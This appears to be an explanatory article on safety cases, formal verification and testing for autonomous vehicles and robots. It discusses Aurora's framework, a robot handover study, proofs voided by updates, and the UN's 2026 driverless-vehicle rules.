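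| A car that detects active signals stops, and waits until the law releases it | The planner ranks this rule above everything except avoiding a collision | A proof about the planner, and a check that the software matches it |
| A remote assistant cannot release the car while it detects active signals | The software ignores such an instruction | The same proof, extended to instructions |
| The parts work together | A fault that the other claims miss would still affect the whole car | 3,000 stopped buses in a row without an illegal pass |

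The proof covers every output that the car's prediction software could produce, so it would have ruled out the planning fault behind Waymo's 2025 recall. It does not cover a bus that the car fails to detect. Simulations can combine glare, rain and lorries in thousands of ways that the cars seldom meet, but the results are only as good as the simulated images. Road data do not have this limitation and could reveal a fault in any part of the system, though 3,000 ordinary stops may not include one in fog. Because the company has only statistics about perception, its main claim has to be a failure rate rather than a guarantee that failures never happen.

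A tree like this also makes omissions easier to find. For example, a regulator could ask whether any line covers a car that comes out of a side street beside a stopped bus.

### Aurora's framework

Aurora's published framework covers the whole company. Its main claim is that the vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and five principles divide that claim:

- Proficient: the vehicle is acceptably safe when everything works.
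- Fail-safe: it is acceptably safe after a fault, such as a damaged sensor or a burst tyre.
- Continuously improving: the company looks for anomalies that could affect safety and resolves them.
- Resilient: the vehicle is acceptably safe despite foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. Most claims about cybersecurity belong here.
- Trustworthy: the public can have confidence in the company as well as in its vehicles.

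Aurora selects the claims that apply to each use. When a trained operator sits in the truck, the safety case includes claims about how the company hires, trains and monitors operators. For a truck without an operator, Aurora drops those claims and adds others, such as the claim that the truck can bring itself to a safe state when it detects a fault. The same driving software may therefore be acceptable in one safety case and not in the other.

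Some claims are about the product, some are about how Aurora develops it, and others are about how Aurora runs it on the road. Engineers have to renew the evidence about the product most often because they keep improving the software. Beuse and Lieu also found it hard to choose one person to be responsible for each claim, since several teams may contribute to the evidence.

Aurora deliberately worded the claims in its safety case loosely. One claim says that Aurora continually reviews current industry standards and documents how it follows them, but it names no standard. Aurora can therefore replace an outdated standard without rewriting the argument, but readers can't tell from the claim how demanding the chosen standards are. The paper describes the structure and a few of the claims, but not the hundreds of pieces of evidence meant to support them. Outsiders can use it to judge whether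 Aurora is addressing the right safety questions, but they would need the evidence to judge how well it has answered them.

### Generating evidence from a robot's model

In many projects, engineers carry out a proof separately and then cite the result in the safety case. If the software changes and nobody repeats the proof, the safety case goes on citing a result about an older version. Yan and colleagues automate most of this link for robots whose software engineers have modelled in RoboChart, a language based on state machines. Their method has four steps:

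1. An engineer rewrites each requirement in restricted English by filling in a template.
2. A program translates it into a formal assertion.
3. A verification tool checks the assertion against the model. Depending on the property, this is FDR, which compares sequences of events, PRISM, which calculates probabilities, or the theorem prover Isabelle.
4. Another program inserts the result into the safety case under the claim it supports.

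They tried the method on a mail delivery robot, a painting robot, a robot that unscrews laptop screens and an underwater vehicle. For one requirement of the mail robot, PRISM checked a model with 643,972 states in about 40 seconds, and repeated the check for eight values of a constant. The translation and insertion steps took less than 0.7 seconds even in the largest example, so an engineer could run them after every change to the model. If a requirement changes, somebody still has to rewrite it in the restricted English.

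The painting robot charges its paint with high voltage, and a spark could ignite paint particles in the air. The controller is therefore required to set its target voltage to zero when the 24-volt power supply is off. The formal version of this requirement is weaker, because FDR reports a violation if the controller does something else first, but not if it does nothing. A controller that froze when the power failed, leaving the old target in place, would pass. The assertion also sets no deadline. The method has templates for deadlines and for showing that software never gets stuck, so engineers could add both checks if they noticed the gap.

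The danger for the underwater vehicle was colliding with structures on the seabed. A proof in Isabelle showed that the vehicle's safety monitor never gets stuck. This property is necessary, but the proof does not show that the monitor reacts early enough. Yan and colleagues claim only that every linked requirement ends up with evidence attached. Their claim does not cover whether the requirements are the right ones or whether the robot's code matches the model.

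### A handover that three methods disagreed about

Different kinds of evidence in a safety case may conflict about the same property. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, used such conflicts to find mistakes. They studied a task in which a robot hands a person a table leg and should let go only if the person's gaze, hand position and pull are all correct. They required 95 percent of handovers to succeed for factory use and 60 percent for research.

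A probabilistic model predicted that almost 100 percent of a robot's handovers would succeed. The researchers had guessed that each sensor was right 95 percent of the time, and the modelled robot could keep reading its sensors until it timed out after 100 seconds. They then ran the robot's real control code in a simulator, where only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded because the robot often dropped the leg it was handing over. The model left out drops, and the simulator exaggerated them. When the physical robot gripped and carried the leg 100 times, it dropped it three times.

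Ten volunteers then attempted ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The robot dropped the leg twice, failed to detect a pull seven times and misjudged the position of the hand three times. After the researchers tuned the simulator to these results, 439 of 500 simulated handovers succeeded. In one failure, the control program crashed because the motion planner did not respond in time. Nobody had considered this fault before, and it had not appeared in the physical trials.

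Correcting the model took more than new numbers. With the measured error rates it still gave almost 100 percent, because those rates described whole handovers and the model applied them to each of many sensor readings. The researchers limited each sensor to one reading per handover and added the drops and the crash. The success rate became

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

These are the chances that the robot detects the pull, locates the hand, keeps its grip and avoids the crash.

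The researchers had fitted the model and the simulator to the trials, so the close agreement between the final figures (88.0 percent from the model, 87.8 from the simulator and 88 from the trials) is not strong confirmation. The errors they found along the way are better evidence that the comparison was worthwhile. The conclusion that the robot is reliable enough for research but not for the factory is also fairly secure, because 88 successes in 100 trials are consistent with a true success rate of about 80 to 93 percent if the trials were independent.

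On other requirements, the methods covered different gaps:

| Requirement | Model | Simulator | Physical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not hand over the object unless the person is ready | Always met | Met in 53 of 53 tests | Never tested |
| Start at restricted speed | Not modelled | Met in 437 of 500 | Met in 78 of 98 |
| Move the hand slower than 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | Not modelled | Never tested | Met in 90 of 90 |

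A proof seems most useful for the requirement not to let go too early. The model appears to show that this requirement is met, but it assumes that the sensors never wrongly report a person as ready. The researchers had no data on such errors because every volunteer was ready every time. The simulator's 53 tests rely on the same assumption, since they counted the person as ready whenever the sensors reported it. A safety case that cited both results as independent support would be misleading unless it also listed this assumption.

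### Why an update can void a proof

An update can void a proof even if engineers leave the proved program alone, because it may break one of the proof's assumptions.

Suppose an 80-kilogram robot travels at up to 1.5 m/s. It reacts to its stop button in 0.2 seconds and then slows by 1 m/s every second, so it stops within 1.7 seconds, which meets a two-second limit. If its owner then adds a 20-kilogram arm, the same braking force slows the robot by only 0.8 m/s every second, and stopping from top speed takes about 2.1 seconds. The original proof that the robot meets the limit no longer applies, even though the proof contains no mistake and the software hasn't changed.

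Topcu and colleagues conclude that assurance is "context-dependent and not once and for all". The context includes the law and public expectations as well as the machine. When Georgia redefined a divided road, for example, developers would have had to re-examine any safety case about school buses there.

Engineers can limit the work by stating what each part assumes and guarantees, as Farrell and colleagues recommend. In the example, the brakes no longer guarantee the old deceleration, so the engineers have to revisit only the claims that depend on it. They could restore the two-second limit by lowering the top speed to 1.4 m/s.

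Others want the safety case to change along with the machine. Farrell and colleagues describe a safety case that monitors and tests would update while the system operates. Yan and colleagues suggest that a robot that adapts its own software could regenerate the evidence before applying an adaptation, and reject any that fails the checks. This would suit the unscrewing robot, which adjusts its behaviour when it finds a new type of screw.

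In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose that a machine check whether it is still within the limits under which a regulator approved it. It would carry a model of its own parts and a model of those limits, which engineers would extract from the safety case. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the machine could disregard it, change the mission or alert an operator. A sensor that reports on time but has lost its calibration is harder to detect. The machine would recognise that it was leaving the conditions it was approved for, but would not approve itself for new ones.

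All these proposals have the same omissions as the original safety case. Certification usually assumes that engineers can list every hazard beforehand, and Fisher, Collins and colleagues doubt that they can do so for complex autonomous systems. Even with a self-check, the Cruise car that pulled over with a woman underneath might have detected nothing wrong, because its designers had not listed that hazard.

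### What the rules demand

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues define regulations as rules set by an authority, and standards as guidance from experts on how to comply. An independent body certifies a system that it judges to be compliant. Certification is a legal judgement that the risk is acceptable and does not scientifically establish that the system is safe.

The main rules for vehicles differ in whether they call for a property of the design, a process or an argument:

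| Rule | Subject | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018 edition) | Hazards from faulty electronics and software in road vehicles | A process, documented in a safety case |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards without any fault, such as a camera that misreads a scene | A process |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI components in road vehicles | A process and an argument |
| UL 4600 (2020, later revised) | Autonomous products, especially driverless vehicles | An argument |
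| IEEE 7009 (2024) | Fail-safe mechanisms in autonomous systems | A process for designing and testing a property, the ability to fail safely |
| UN rules on automated driving (2026) | Driverless road vehicles | A process, an argument and monitoring in service |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act (2024) | Self-driving vehicles in Great Britain | An outcome: the vehicle can drive safely and legally |
| US federal safety standards | New motor vehicles of all kinds | Properties of equipment, such as brakes |

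None of these rules requires a formal proof of how a vehicle drives. The ISO, UL and IEEE documents are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. UL 4600 addresses safety cases most directly, since assessors use it to judge how thorough a safety case is. Beuse and Lieu had to add their own claims about test drives with a human operator because UL 4600 excluded such drives by design.

The UN's vehicle regulators adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on June 24, 2026, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system for the whole life of the product and present structured evidence that the product poses no unreasonable risk. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026)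 reports that they must also monitor their vehicles in service and equip them to store data. Simulators must meet credibility criteria too, according to UN News (2026). The handover study illustrates the need for such criteria, because the robot in its first simulator dropped the table leg far more often than the real robot did.

According to session notes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and reports from service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the draft set no single performance threshold. This lets regulators apply the same rules to very different designs. But "no unreasonable risk" is no easier to check than "drive reasonably", so the standard a car must meet in practice depends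 on the manufacturer's argument and on how hard the auditors question it. In September 2026, officials were still revising the guidance on interpreting the rules.

The rules consist of a global technical regulation and UN Regulation No. 185, which is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. Xinhua reported that the United States endorsed the global regulation, but endorsement alone does not make it US law. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator uses investigations and recalls afterwards. In 2023, Beuse and Lieu noted that no federal standard covered the performance of automated driving systems.

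The British act is more specific, requiring its safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Waymo's published comparison with average drivers would not be enough to show that its vehicles meet this goal. The act leaves the details to later regulations, and the government planned to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027.

Robot standards come closer to requiring that a safety property be designed in. The separation formula in ISO 10218 gives engineers a distance they can calculate and check, and ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal care robots, includes requirements for inherently safe design. But Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues found in 2020 that most standards had little or nothing on autonomy and uncertainty. Delivery robots may need a new category in the UN's vehicle rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness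 for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

### What engineers still lack

A developer who has to present an argument needs to know what makes one convincing. Thirty people, most of them university researchers, discussed this and related problems at a workshop in the Netherlands in June 2024. Farrell and colleagues published the results on June 25, 2026. The participants drew on 11 projects, including mine drones, home robots and autonomous cars, but the workshop was not a representative survey of industry.

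Engineers cannot yet calculate how much confidence a proof, a simulation and a set of trials provide together, and they may not be sure that all three examined the same property. The handover study had this problem, because "ready" referred to a sensor reading in its simulator tests but to the person's actual state in the physical trials. Engineers also do not know how many tests are enough for a machine that will meet situations its designers did not foresee.

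Another gap is that a single accuracy figure for perception doesn't show how serious each error is. Farrell and colleagues point out that mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign is less serious than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign. A car may also mistake a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. To use test results in a safety case, engineers therefore need to know what each error would make the car do.

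Part of the group rated the projects from 0 to 5 on various characteristics. The risk ratings were all 4 or 5, while the ratings for strictness of regulation ranged from 1 to 5. These scores are subjective, but they suggest that engineers in fields with similar risks face very different demands for evidence.

Formal verification still needs specialists. Engineers typically apply it to a few dozen safety-critical requirements, according to Yan and colleagues. That may be enough for a robot's stop button and speed limits, but not for the roughly 200 rules nuTonomy expected its cars to need.

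Farrell and colleagues expect templates for evidence within ten years, reusable patterns for safety cases in ten to twenty, and broad acceptance by regulators only after that. The UN already accepts safety cases, although engineers have not yet agreed on how to judge them.

### Persuasion or disclosure

The company that writes a safety case usually wants to sell the machine. Critics object that it therefore looks for evidence that the machine is safe and has little reason to look for evidence that it isn't. A well-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, and an official review found that the safety case had missed the danger. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as mere paperwork.

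Defenders reply that a structured argument exposes hidden assumptions. The handover study partly supports them, because the researchers published their model and stated that they had set the rate of false "ready" readings to zero. Any reader can see how much depends on that assumption. If the researchers had reported only that the robot "always" waits until the person is ready, nobody outside the laboratory could have challenged the claim.

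The reply works only if outsiders can see the evidence and are free to challenge it, and if the claims could turn out to be false. A regulator could check "fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000" by counting the buses, but "acceptably safe" lets the company decide what counts as a failure.

Beuse and Lieu urge every company to publish its safety case but oppose making safety cases compulsory, because developers might then write them only to satisfy the regulator. The Nimrod review gives this worry some weight. But Aurora has a commercial interest in avoiding such a duty, and under a voluntary system the companies with the weakest safety cases can keep them private. The UN's approach, which combines a compulsory safety case with an audit and in-service reports, is probably better than either extreme, since a count of real violations can contradict a well-written document. For this to work, regulators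 would need to require companies to report violations that injure nobody, such as passing a stopped school bus, and how often their vehicles faced the same situation.
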